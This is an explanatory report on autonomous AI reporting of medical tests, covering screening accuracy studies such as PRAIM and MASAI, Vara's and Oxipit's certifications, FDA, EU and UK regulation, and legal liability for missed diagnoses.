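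Clinicians who sign one report at a time also miss faults that only show up across many cases. Sánchez describes a program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from hospital records. Hundreds of American hospitals used it before it had an independent test. When researchers checked 38,455 hospital stays, they found that the program had missed two thirds of the sepsis cases and that 88% of its alerts were false.

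## Which tests can be reported with no clinician reading them?

Signing off reports takes clinicians' time, even though the great majority contain no error. Where nearly all tests are normal, as in screening, sign-off corrects few reports, and software can now legally report some tests without it. Patient safety then depends on which results the software may report alone and how its errors would be detected.

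### Blood tests and diabetic eye screening

Routine blood results are the least controversial case. Autoverification rules like those in Çanakkale check only whether a result is fit to release and pass the exceptions to a specialist, so interpretation stays with the doctor who ordered the test. Releasing a result is harder to separate from interpreting it for a test such as HbA1c, where a value above the cut-off usually establishes the diagnosis.

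Eye screening goes further, because the software itself interprets the image. Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the small blood vessels at the back of the eye, can threaten a person's sight before they notice anything. According to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*, a program called IDx-DR became the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine when the FDA authorised it in April 2018. Primary care staff photograph the retina, and the program determines whether the patient has more than mild retinopathy. Patients who test positive go to an eye specialist, and those who test negative come back in a year. If the photographs are too poor, the program gives no result.

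Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company behind IDx-DR, led the trial that supported the authorisation. It enrolled 900 people with diabetes in primary care clinics. The program found 87% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91% of the others. Missing about one case in eight is easier to defend here than it would be for a cancer test, because retinopathy usually worsens over years, the patient is due another photograph in 12 months, and many people with diabetes would otherwise have no eye examination at all.

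### Normal chest X-rays

ChestLink, from the company Oxipit, received the first European certificate for imaging software that issues a final report alone. It may report a chest X-ray only when it is highly confident that the image shows no abnormality. Oxipit says that all other X-rays go to a radiologist, who will find that most of them are normal too. A hospital first runs the program on its archive to see how much work it could take over. The program then writes preliminary reports, which hospital and Oxipit staff monitor, before it starts reporting alone. Oxipit estimates that ChestLink could take over up to 30% of a hospital's daily chest X-rays.

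Several research groups have tested software for clearing normal chest X-rays without a clinician reading them. The review *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* gives enough detail to work out, for each test, how often a "normal" result was wrong and what share of all the abnormal X-rays the software labelled normal.

| Patients | X-rays cleared | Abnormal X-rays among them | "Normal" results that were wrong | Share of abnormal X-rays cleared |
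|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish hospital patients | 130 of 1,529 | 10 | 1 in 13 | 0.9% |
| Patients of an English hospital trust | 390 of 993 | 3 | 1 in 130 | 0.6% |
| Visa applicants in the United Arab Emirates | 936,252 of 1,309,443 | 749 | 1 in 1,250 | 3.8% |
| General population in India | 1,010,825 of 1,012,851 | 1,011 | 1 in 1,000 | 33% |

Judging this software requires both the share of abnormal tests it clears and the share of its "normal" results that are wrong. The Danish software cleared fewer than 1% of the abnormal X-rays, but 1 in 13 of its "normal" results was wrong because 72% of the patients had an abnormality. Only 0.3% of the people in the Indian study had an abnormality, so that software's "normal" results were right 999 times in 1,000 even though it cleared a third of the people with abnormalities.

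The best result in the review *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* comes from a Russian study of routine check-ups. Software cleared 315,491 of 575,549 X-rays, and 290 of those it cleared were abnormal, about 1 in 1,090. The review gives the software 99.9% sensitivity and perfect specificity, but those figures count every X-ray it did not clear as abnormal, which would mean that 45% of people at routine check-ups had an abnormality. The review puts the usual share at 1% to 20%. If the share was 5%, the software missed about 1% of the abnormal X-rays, which is still good. Yuriy Vasilev led both the study and the review, which concludes that such software is ready for clinical practice.

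A hospital also can't let a program built to assist radiologists report alone at its usual setting. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Accuracy of an Artificial Intelligence Tool for Pulmonary Abnormalities* tested ChestEye, another Oxipit program, on 1,470 patients, nearly all of them outpatients. ChestEye classified 1,089 X-rays as free of findings, but 93 of those (about 1 in 12) had one.

Radiologists also disagree on what "normal" means. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* that old, stable scarring may be unremarkable in an elderly patient with lung disease but unexpected in a young one. Studies define normal differently, which changes both the share of X-rays that software can clear and the number of misses. A lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is clear, and software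 that analyses only the image cannot identify that need. British radiation rules currently require a person to sign every imaging report, so no hospital there can use ChestLink alone.

### How to set a "clearly normal" threshold

Breast screening is a simpler case because the software looks for only one disease. A developer starts with mammograms from earlier years and records of which women turned out to have cancer, including cancers that appeared after a clear result. The software scores each mammogram by how suspicious it looks, and the developer chooses a score below which the software will clear a mammogram.

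In a hypothetical set of 100,000 mammograms, 600 are from women with cancer. The developer sets the threshold so that the software clears the less suspicious half, which includes 6 of the cancers. About 1 in 8,300 of the women cleared would then have cancer. Radiologists would read the remaining 50,000 mammograms, which contain the other 594 cancers.

Leaving these mammograms unread would delay fewer than 6 cancer diagnoses, because radiologists would not have caught all 6 cancers. The software rates the mammograms in the bottom half as low risk, and many would look healthy to a radiologist as well. If two radiologists would have found 3 of the 6, clearing the mammograms unread delays diagnosis for 3 women, and the other 3 would have received a normal result anyway.

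*Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian study of 30,724 examinations in which software could have cut reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. In the invented set, 2.7% of 600 would be 16 cancers. If clearing half misses 6 and clearing 70% misses 16, the extra 20,000 mammograms contain 10 cancers, or 1 in 2,000, which is about four times the rate in the first 50,000. The average for the whole cleared group doesn't show this difference, so a developer should count the cancers in the mammograms just below the threshold before moving it.

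Small counts are also unreliable. If a test set contains 6 cancers below the threshold, the long-run number could be anywhere from about 2 to 13 by chance alone. A scanner that shifts the software's scores slightly up or down also moves patients across the threshold. When researchers ran Google's mammography software on 9,266 live cases at 12 British sites, the data had shifted enough that the threshold needed resetting, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*.

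### PRAIM and MASAI

The two largest studies of AI in breast screening are PRAIM in Germany and MASAI in Sweden. Radiologists read every mammogram in both, so neither tested autonomous reporting.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the PRAIM study, which covered 461,818 women at 12 sites. Vara's software tagged the least suspicious mammograms as normal in the radiologists' worklist. If a radiologist dismissed a mammogram that the software found highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert prompted them to look again. At least one of the two radiologists used the software for 260,739 women, and neither did for the other 201,079. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it. They recalled almost the same share of women, 3.7% with the software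 and 3.8% without it.

PRAIM was not randomised. Radiologists chose case by case whether to use the software, and some used Vara's viewer to read the mammograms tagged normal, then switched to another program for the rest. This left more cancers in the comparison group. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this statistically, and the result persisted in several checks, but the uncorrected detection rates were closer, at 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000 women. Of the extra cancer found per 1,000 women, 0.6 was ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts, some of which would never have caused harm.

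For autonomous reporting, the most useful part of PRAIM is the group of 262,055 mammograms tagged normal. Radiologists read them anyway, recalled 3,067 of the women and found 45 cancers, or one for every 68 women recalled. The software alone would have missed these 45 cancers, which correspond to the added harm in the invented example and come to about 10 per 100,000 women screened. By comparison, safety-net alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses in the software group. That is a benefit of up to 78 per 100,000 women, because the second radiologist might have flagged some of those cancers without the alert.

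Eisemann and colleagues also modelled what would have happened if nobody had read the mammograms the software tagged normal. The radiologists would still have found 16.7% more cancers than without the software, with 15% fewer recalls and 56.7% less reading.

The figure of 45 may be too low. In the comparison group, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 mammograms tagged normal. At that rate, they would have found about 36 among the 154,891 in the software group, bringing the total to about 61, but they found 20. Chance or the radiologists' choice of cases could explain the gap. Radiologists may instead have looked less carefully after seeing the word "normal", and half of these mammograms took 16 seconds or less to read. Cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed will show up only in the follow-up that Eisemann and colleagues plan.

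MASAI, the randomised Swedish trial, already has that follow-up. Its software raised sensitivity, and interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds, were no more common with it. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) estimate that the true difference in interval cancers lies between 35% fewer and 18% more, within the 20% increase they had set in advance as acceptable. The software group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer that were larger than about two centimetres (38 against 48).

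MASAI is therefore strong evidence that a screening program can safely go from two readers to one for most women. It is much weaker evidence for going from one reader to none, because a single radiologist who sees the software's marks can still catch what the software underrates.

A Spanish study of 31,301 women came closer to testing that step. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a strategy in which software classed some mammograms as low risk and treated them as normal, while two radiologists with AI support read the rest. Compared with ordinary double reading, radiologists' workload fell by 63.6%, and detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. Recalls rose from 4.8% to 5.5%, or about seven more for each extra cancer. The extra cancers must have been found in the mammograms that radiologists read, since the others were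 all treated as normal. Allegretto does not report how many women in the low-risk group were later diagnosed with cancer, and the safety of the strategy depends on that number.

### Vara's certificate and its monitoring

In September 2026 Vara received European certification, in a medium-to-high risk class, for software that reports some screening mammograms as normal without a radiologist reading them. The software may clear only examinations it classifies as clearly normal, and at least one radiologist must read all the others, according to VI Partners' *Vara receives world-first CE certification for autonomous AI in breast cancer screening* (2026). The certification covers organised screening of women without symptoms, so a woman who has found a lump still needs a radiologist. National guidelines decide whether a screening programme may use the software, and Vara did not expect programmes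 to switch immediately.

Vara cites PRAIM as an important part of the evidence for the certificate. The Next Web makes the fair objection that PRAIM tested a different arrangement. Even the modelled version of PRAIM kept two radiologists for every mammogram not tagged normal, while the certificate allows one. Vara funded PRAIM. In its announcement, Vara does not give the share of mammograms that the certified software will clear or how many cancers the company expects among them.

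Clearing normal mammograms also does nothing by itself to find more cancers. In *Strategies for integrating artificial intelligence into mammography screening programmes*, a simulation funded by Vara, Fisches and colleagues compared seven ways of using the company's software on past examinations, including 1.66 million from Germany. Clearing normal mammograms was the only one that showed no potential to improve screening results. The best results came from letting the software decide the clearest normal and suspicious cases and sending the uncertain ones to radiologists. On the German data, this approach found 6.85 cancers per 1,000 examinations, compared with 6.32 in the actual programme, with fewer recalls and 84% less reading. A programme that uses the software only to clear normal mammograms saves radiologists' time, but patients benefit only if radiologists use that time well.

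Vara attributes the certificate mainly to a monitoring system called ATMON. Vara says ATMON tracks each site's threshold setting, changes in mammography equipment, the health of the computer system, daily performance signals, and recall and cancer detection rates. If any signal leaves its defined limits, ATMON returns the site to full reading by radiologists.

These signals reveal faults at very different speeds. The typical PRAIM site screened about 40,000 women in 20 months, or roughly 2,000 women and 12 or 13 cancers a month. If the software there began to cause one cancer in five to be missed, the monthly count would fall by two or three, and it would take about eight months to tell the fall from chance. A new scanner that raised the share of mammograms cleared from 57% to 67% would stand out within a week, since the site reads about 100 a day. A record of equipment changes is available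 immediately. ATMON should catch a sudden technical fault quickly, but a fault that cleared the wrong women without changing the share cleared could go undetected for most of a year. Vara's announcement gives neither the limits nor the time the system has taken to catch faults in practice.

### The dispute over chest X-rays

Two radiologists from the University of Pennsylvania debated the case for going further at the December 2025 meeting of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). Saurabh Jha argued that a chest X-ray is now a data point rather than a diagnosis, like a white blood cell count, which goes out without a pathologist rechecking it. Carey reports in *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?* that Jha would make radiologists quality controllers and have software summarise portable (bedside) X-rays under three headings: where the tubes and lines are, whether the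 lungs hold more or less air than before, and whether there is a pneumothorax.

Jha's proposal is stronger than the analogy behind it. Laboratories check white cell counts against control samples with known values, but hospitals have no equivalent control patient for X-rays. A chest X-ray can also be more than a data point, since many of those that English general practitioners ordered in LungIMPACT were the first step towards a lung cancer diagnosis. But a very ill patient on a ward often has another X-ray soon afterwards and a team at the bedside, so a mistake has a good chance of being noticed. However, misplaced tubes, the first item on Jha's list, were a weak point for the Mayo Clinic's report-writing model.

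Warren Gefter replied that current models are not accurate, reliable or comprehensive enough to interpret chest X-rays alone. One example was a model that reported a hip replacement on a chest X-ray. Autonomous use would also need continuous, real-time detection of drift, which Gefter said does not exist. But Gefter accepted that software does well at narrower jobs, such as picking out normal X-rays or screening for tuberculosis where doctors are scarce. The two disagree mainly about models that write whole reports.

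The evidence on those models favours Gefter. Eun Kyoung Hong, who judged the debate, compared four of them and found invented statements in between 5% and 55% of their reports, according to RSNA's *AI and Chest X-Rays*. SimonMed, an American imaging chain, is exploring autonomous chest X-ray reports. Its model found 62.6% of lung nodules at first and 80.8% after training on the chain's own X-rays, according to Business News This Week's *SimonMed to Showcase Advances in AI-Powered Fracture Detection and Automated Radiology Reporting* (2026). With no reader, its reports would still leave out almost one nodule in five. Hong's conditions include zero invented statements, but a rate no higher than radiologists' would be enough, since their reports contain a few as well.

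In RSNA's informal poll, 68.4% sided with Gefter. Patients may be even more wary. Nash and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5% supported autonomous AI.

The American College of Radiology and RSNA had objected on broader grounds in a 2020 letter asking the FDA to hold off on autonomous imaging software, as Ridley reports in *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*. They argued that scanners and imaging methods vary so much between hospitals that software may fail to transfer, and that nobody had a dependable way to check its performance over time. They also argued that software replacing a physician must use the patient's context and notice findings that nobody asked about. They suggested starting with software that adds findings, such as unreported osteoporosis or emphysema on scans taken for other reasons.

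Site-by-site monitoring like Vara's is meant to address the objection about checking software over time. The concern about unexpected findings still applies to chest X-rays, where the software has to rule out every disease an X-ray can show. It matters much less in breast screening, where a radiologist is also looking for only one disease.

### Conditions for reporting alone

The question has to be narrow enough for someone to count the wrong answers. It also matters whether those wrong answers ever come to light:

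| Test | What the software decides | How a miss comes to light |
|---|---|---|
| Blood test | Whether the number is fit to release | It clashes with the symptoms or a repeat test |
| Eye photograph | Whether retinopathy is more than mild | Next year's photograph |
| Mammogram | Whether it is clearly normal | A cancer between rounds or at the next one |
| Chest X-ray | Whether anything at all is abnormal | Often only when the patient gets worse |

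A hospital needs to know what share of its own diseased patients the software misses, and what share of the patients it clears are diseased, because the Danish and Indian results show how far the two rates can differ. Where no later test would reveal a miss, someone has to check the cleared results. Nash and colleagues propose that radiologists report a random selection of the chest X-rays that software has cleared. This would work for a program that is wrong once in 130, but not for the hypothetical mammography threshold, where re-reading 5% of the cleared mammograms (2,500) would be unlikely to find even one cancer. Screening programmes have to check cancer registries for later diagnoses among the women they cleared. That is slow, so it makes sense to start with few sites and a low threshold.

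The hospital must also be able to stop reporting tests unread. A safeguard like ATMON's, which hands the reading back to radiologists, works only if enough of them are available. If a programme cleared 57% of its mammograms unread and cut its radiologists' hours to match, returning to full reading when the software became unreliable would more than double the remaining radiologists' work and create a backlog. For the safeguard to work, the programme has to keep radiologists in reserve, which uses up part of the saving.

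## What do regulators require of software that interprets tests?

Vara and Oxipit needed European certificates before they could sell software that reports on its own, and each certificate covers only the use that the company applied for. American and British regulators also assess a product for its stated purpose, known as its intended use. A company may therefore be allowed to sell a classifier for sorting a reading queue but not to sell the same classifier for clearing patients.

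### Routes to the American market

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk and puts most software that interprets tests in class II, the middle one. Makers of class II devices have general duties, such as registration and quality control, and must also meet "special controls" that the FDA writes for each type of product. These often include a particular kind of accuracy study.

Most of these makers apply for 510(k) clearance, which requires them to show that the new product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, called the predicate. Both must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise new kinds of safety questions or make the product less safe or effective. The makers do not have to show that patients do better with the new product. The FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices this way in 2025, as Carey reports in *FDA strikes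 down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*.

A new kind of product has no predicate, so its maker can ask for De Novo review. The FDA then judges the product on its own merits and, if satisfied, creates a category with special controls. Later products can use the first one as their predicate. IDx-DR, the eye-screening program, took this route in 2018, and so did a program that looks for wrist fractures. The fracture program's category now also covers software that looks for cancer.

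The FDA requires premarket approval, its strictest review, for class III devices. Software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms needed this approval from 1998 until 2020, when the FDA moved it to class II.

### A clearance in detail

On 28 July 2026 the FDA cleared SMART-B, which analyses breast ultrasound images and writes up the findings. Its maker, See-Mode, is part of RadNet's subsidiary DeepHealth, and RadNet plans to offer the tool across its American imaging centres by the end of the year, according to Healthcare Dive.

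SMART-B draws a box around one suspicious lesion on two views, suggests a BI-RADS category, and describes the lesion under five headings, such as shape and margin, using 20 standard terms in all. It assembles these into a report that a physician must review and approve. Its predicate, a Taiwanese program called BU-CAD, does much the same but also scores how likely the lesion is to be cancer.

The FDA (2026) summary published with the clearance letter describes two studies. In the first, 16 radiologists read 589 past cases with and without the software, a month apart. The main measure gave credit only if the radiologist marked the lesion in the right place. On that measure, the score rose from 0.824 without the software to 0.897 with it, out of 1. Without the location requirement, the score rose only from 0.893 to 0.909, so much of the gain came from marking lesions more precisely.

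The radiologists' sensitivity rose by 8 percentage points with the software, and their specificity fell by 4.4. If 100 of 1,000 patients had cancer, the radiologists would catch 8 more cancers and wrongly flag about 40 more women, which may be a good trade in breast imaging. About half of the study cases were cancers, so the study cannot show how radiologists would behave when nearly every lesion is harmless.

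In the second study, the software worked alone on 972 patients. It flagged 94.7% of the cancers but also nearly half of the benign lesions, and it assigned the correct BI-RADS category 75.8% of the time. The FDA only had to decide whether the program could assist a physician, and these results would not have made it a safe replacement for one. See-Mode took all the test cases from sources it had not used for training, and it tested the boxes, categories and descriptive terms separately.

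### Decision support outside the device rules

Some software that advises doctors is not legally a device. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted decision-support software that meets four conditions:

- It does not process a medical image, a signal from a laboratory analyser, or a pattern such as an ECG.
- It works from medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
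- It supports a health professional's decision.
- It lets that professional check the basis of its advice instead of mainly relying on it.

The condition about images and signals keeps classifiers, ECG programs and report-drafting models under the device rules. The FDA explains which software counts as a device in guidance that it revised on 6 January 2026 and reissued on 29 January, which Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces. Software that turns an analyser's signal into a potassium level is a device, but software that suggests treatment options based on a potassium level already in the record may be exempt. Software for urgent decisions is not exempt, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to check its reasoning, and neither is software that advises patients.

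The 2026 revision mostly loosens oversight of language models that work on text. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules for a program that summarises a radiologist's own findings and recommends a single diagnosis, as long as a clinician reviews and finalises the text. Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute told Carey, in *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, that the agency would have regulated such a program under its 2022 guidance. If the program also analyses the image, the device rules apply in full.

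Whether the FDA regulates a program depends heavily on its inputs, which are easy to check but do not always reflect the risk. A program that overstates a tentative finding in a radiologist's report could mislead a doctor as badly as one that misreads the X-ray. Language models that proofread reports use only text, so many of them probably fall outside the rules. A hospital that buys one cannot assume that the FDA has checked how often it raises false alarms.

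### Draft reports and thousands of findings

As of June 2026, no company had permission to sell a model that drafts free-text reports from images, according to Palmer, and Cognita's and Aidoc's models still lacked it in November. The FDA gave Cognita a breakthrough designation for chest X-rays in March, reportedly the first for generative AI in radiology, according to Hall (2026), in *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA’s Breakthrough Device Designation*. Aidoc received one in June that covers its First Read software only for detecting and describing four life-threatening findings.

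A designation brings more regular contact with the FDA, more flexible trial designs where appropriate, and priority review. It does not allow the company to sell the product. Nearly 1,300 products have one, and the FDA does not usually explain why a product qualified, so a designation is weak evidence of how well the product works.

Hospitals use these models in research studies that an institutional review board, a kind of ethics committee, has approved. Research use can be large. Cognita's models had drafted about 8 million reports by late October. By comparison, See-Mode's clearance was based on tests in 972 patients.

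See-Mode could test everything its software was able to report, because the list was short. A model that writes free text may name thousands of findings, and Sham Sokka of DeepHealth told Palmer that such models have to be highly specific as well as sensitive. Suppose that a model wrongly reports each finding in only 1 of every 1,000 X-rays without it, and that these errors are independent:

| Findings the model can report | Normal X-rays with at least one false finding | Error rate per finding needed to keep this at 5% |
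|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1 in 20 |
| 20 | 2% | 1 in 390 |
| 100 | 10% | 1 in 1,950 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1 in 19,500 |

This model would pass a separate study of each finding with 99.9% specificity, although 63% of its reports on healthy people would contain a mistake if errors were independent. Real errors overlap, so the true share would be lower, but measuring it requires tests of whole reports.

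Sensitivity raises a different problem, because many findings are rare. Measuring a sensitivity of about 90% to within 5 percentage points takes roughly 140 patients with the finding. If the finding appears in 1 of every 3,000 X-rays, researchers need about 420,000 X-rays to find that many patients. For 1,000 findings, experts would have to confirm about 140,000 cases, which would take over 9,000 hours if two experts each spent two minutes on every case. They would then have to repeat some of that work for side, size, severity and change over time.

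In August 2026 the FDA suggested a different approach in a discussion paper on generative AI. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) compares it to licensing doctors, who aren't tested on every possible case. A maker would run the finished product through standard tests of knowledge, safety and consistency, including how it behaves when uncertain, and then confirm the results in more realistic settings, such as past cases, shadow mode or a prospective study. The maker would need more evidence the more independently the software acts and the more harm a wrong answer could do.

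Testing doctors on a sample of skills works partly because a doctor who can recognise a small pneumothorax will almost always recognise a large one. Report-writing models are less predictable. Lingshu, for example, failed to mention a large pneumothorax. A competency test for these models would therefore need many more examples of obvious, dangerous findings than a doctor's examination does.

Another question in the paper is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, strongly supports this, arguing that a study before launch tests one version on one group of patients. That is true, but monitoring the number of flags can take weeks to reveal that a program has started to miss disease.

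None of this is policy yet. In *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA describes the document as neither draft nor final guidance. The agency accepted comments until 19 October. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019 and that key guidance followed only years later.

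### The petition to skip premarket review

In October 2025 Harrison.ai, which makes radiology software, asked the FDA to exempt some products from 510(k) review. Under its proposal, a company with clearance for one detection or diagnosis program could sell others without a new application. Triage software would qualify only if the company already had clearance for a triage program. In return, companies would monitor performance after sale, let hospitals export the software's results, and sell only to sites that trained their users.

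Harrison.ai mainly argued that American patients get less. Companies often sell a broad product in Europe and a much narrower one in the United States, because each new use can require another application, as Carey explains in *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*. A company that has passed review once already has a quality system, which the FDA could still inspect. And if the cost of clearance leaves a hospital without software, its radiologists may miss findings that the software would have caught.

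The American College of Radiology (2026) wanted far stronger conditions on the exemption, including public summaries of each product's performance and compulsory participation in an independent national registry, but did not oppose it outright. Its members worried that the exemption would shift the work of checking software to hospitals, which receive no dedicated payment for it. A large academic hospital might be able to do this checking, but a small practice would have to trust the software's maker.

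The FDA rejected the petition on 1 April 2026. Its strongest evidence came from its own files on one type of detection or diagnosis software. Over several years, the agency had put on hold every application that it eventually cleared, in each case partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of those companies already had clearance for a similar product. A hold can result from poor paperwork rather than unsafe software, but the record undermines the claim that one clearance shows a company can test the next product properly.

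The FDA also rejected the argument that radiologists would notice faulty software. A radiologist often cannot tell without a biopsy whether an alarm on a mammogram is false.

Under the exemption proposed in the petition, See-Mode could probably have sold SMART-B, its breast tool, without FDA review, because it already had clearance for a thyroid ultrasound tool in the same category. The public would then not have had the summary showing that the software alone flagged nearly half of benign lesions. But the review took six months, and radiologists using the software in the study found more cancers.

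### Europe and the United Kingdom

The European Union's medical device regulation has four classes, based on risk. Software that informs a diagnosis is normally in class IIa. It is in class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm the patient or lead to surgery, and in class III if the decision could cause death or irreversible harm. Makers certify most class I products themselves, but for the higher classes they need a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation authorised by a member state. Laboratory tests and their software have a separate regulation, with classes from A (lowest risk) to D.

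The EU's AI Act adds requirements for high-risk systems, which include any AI medical device that needs a notified body's assessment. One is human oversight, so the maker must design the system to let its overseers understand its limits, resist automation bias, override its output and stop it. The hospital must assign trained people to oversee it. The Act does not require a person to read every result, so it does not in itself rule out autonomous reporting like Vara's.

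These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley. It moved the start date for AI in medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026*. The 2 December 2027 date given in many summaries applies to other systems, such as hiring software. By August 2027 the European Commission must decide which of the Act's requirements to limit for medical devices because device law already gives equal protection.

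Products already on sale may be exempt from the oversight rules for longer. Before the final vote, Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, quoted critics who warned that a system sold before the start date would not have to comply unless its maker changed it significantly. The final law keeps such a grace period, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. A hospital could therefore be using two similar programs in 2029, only one of which has to meet the oversight rules, though the older program would still need its device certificate.

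Great Britain's device regulations date from 2002 and put much diagnostic software in the lowest class, where makers certify their own products. The medicines regulator, the MHRA, wants to move more of this software into higher classes. Companies can also sell products in Great Britain that carry the European CE mark, and Northern Ireland follows EU device law. Even when software can legally be sold, the British radiation rules on signing reports still apply to how hospitals use it.

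### Laboratory directors

The FDA reviews analysers and tests, but each laboratory chooses its own autoverification limits. Under CLIA, the American law on laboratory quality, the laboratory director is responsible for the accuracy of every result, whether or not a person looked at it. The director must make sure staff verify a test's performance before using it on patients, run control samples, and take part in proficiency testing, the American term for external quality assessment. If the laboratory finds an error in a result it has released, it must promptly tell whoever ordered the test and issue a corrected report.

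The College of American Pathologists, which accredits many laboratories, has requirements for autoverification. The laboratory director must approve its use in writing. Staff must test the autoverification rules before switching them on, at least once a year afterwards, and after any change that could affect them. The laboratory must also be able to identify which results went out automatically and to stop automatic release quickly.

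These checks can confirm that the rules work as written but miss errors in the measurements. For HbA1c, American proficiency testing accepts a result within 8% of the target. An analyser that reads 5% too high would usually pass, although an error of that size can lead to a false diagnosis of diabetes. A careful director would set tighter limits than the law does and monitor the average of patients' results.

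### Updates and harm reports after sale

A software maker's duties continue after clearance. See-Mode must review, approve and document every change to its design, even if the change is too small to need a new application. A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new 510(k). A maker can also submit a predetermined change control plan, which sets out future updates and how the maker will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can release those updates without applying again. The agency offered Harrison.ai this option as an alternative to the exemption.

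Updates are harder to control if a product runs on another company's language model, because that company could change the model without the device maker knowing. Innolitics has suggested rerunning a fixed test every night to catch such changes, but this might not detect changes in how the model handles unusual patients.

American makers must normally tell the FDA within 30 days of learning that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could do so if it happened again. Hospitals have 10 working days to report deaths to the FDA and the maker, and serious injuries to the maker. Doctors in private practice do not have to report. In the EU and Great Britain, makers have up to 15 days to report most serious incidents and less time for deaths.

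Incident reporting systems work best when a device fails visibly, but the failure is not visible when software overlooks a tumour. Before anyone can report the miss, someone has to discover the tumour, check what the software reported on the earlier scan, and decide that it contributed to the delay. If, hypothetically, hospitals discovered one in five harmful misses, traced half of those to the software and reported half of what they traced, the regulator would hear about 1 in 20. The FDA warns that its public database of reports cannot show how often a device causes harm, partly because people underreport.

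A low number of reports is therefore weak evidence that a program is safe, and a high number may mean only that its users are more careful. The American College of Radiology's proposed registry would collect results from every participating site, including those where nobody had noticed a problem, and compare each site with national figures. It could show that a program flags far fewer scans at one hospital than at others, but someone would still have to re-read scans there to find out whether it was missing disease.

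## Who is legally responsible when an automated finding is wrong?

The FDA can order a faulty program off the market, but it does not compensate the patients it harmed. Patients who want compensation have to bring a claim, usually for negligence against a clinician or hospital, or for product liability against the program's maker. Most of these claims settle privately, and very few courts have ruled on a case where software interpreted the test. Lawyers therefore mostly rely on rules that courts developed for doctors, drugs and machines.

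### What a patient has to prove

A negligence claim has four parts, and the patient has to prove all of them:

- Duty: the defendant owed the patient reasonable care.
- Breach: the defendant fell below the standard of care, meaning what a reasonably competent clinician would have done.
- Causation: the patient would probably have fared better without the breach.
- Harm: the patient suffered an injury or loss.

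Radiologists owe a duty of care even to patients they never meet, so that duty is rarely disputed in claims against them. In a claim against a software company, whether it owed the patient a duty can decide the case. Whether a duty was breached depends heavily on expert witnesses. In England, doctors generally escape liability if a responsible body of their colleagues would have done the same, provided there is a logical basis for doing so. American courts also look mainly to what competent doctors do.

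Standards of competent medical practice can change. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* describes an emerging argument that once a tool is accurate and common enough, a doctor could be negligent for not using it. Such liability seems unlikely soon for software that many hospitals don't own.

Many claims over late diagnoses fail because the patient cannot prove that the delay caused the harm. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), an English doctor had wrongly told a patient that a lump was benign, and the delay cut the patient's chance of surviving ten years without disease from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords rejected the claim because a cure had been unlikely even with prompt treatment. Some American states, including Massachusetts, instead award damages in proportion to the lost chance. If full damages were $1 million, a patient whose chance fell from 42%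 to 25% would receive $170,000. A program that delayed the diagnosis of mostly hard-to-cure cancers could therefore harm many English patients, few of whom could win in court.

A hospital is liable for its employees' negligence even if its managers did nothing wrong. Many American radiologists work for separate companies, so a patient suing the hospital may have to show that the radiologist appeared to be hospital staff. A hospital can also be negligent itself, for example by installing software without testing it on its own scanners or by using a threshold that doesn't suit its patients. Records from a shadow-mode trial could help either side in such a case.

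### Claims against the maker

In a product liability claim, the patient often doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. Under strict liability, they only have to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. American law recognises three kinds of defect: a fault in an individual item, a bad design, and an inadequate warning. Every copy of a program is normally the same, so claims over software are mostly about design or warnings.

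American courts developed strict liability for physical goods and disagree about whether software counts as a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a teenager's death go ahead against Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, but only where they concerned the app's design. If a court decides that a program is not a product, a patient can still sue its maker but has to prove negligence.

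The learned intermediary doctrine is one of two American doctrines that can protect a manufacturer. Under it, a company that makes prescription drugs or devices only has to warn the physician, who is supposed to advise the patient. A company that told hospitals its program often misses small nodules has probably met its duty to warn, even if no patient was told. The doctrine doesn't excuse a bad design or protect a company that kept a known weakness from physicians. It also fits poorly when patients use a product without a physician's involvement.

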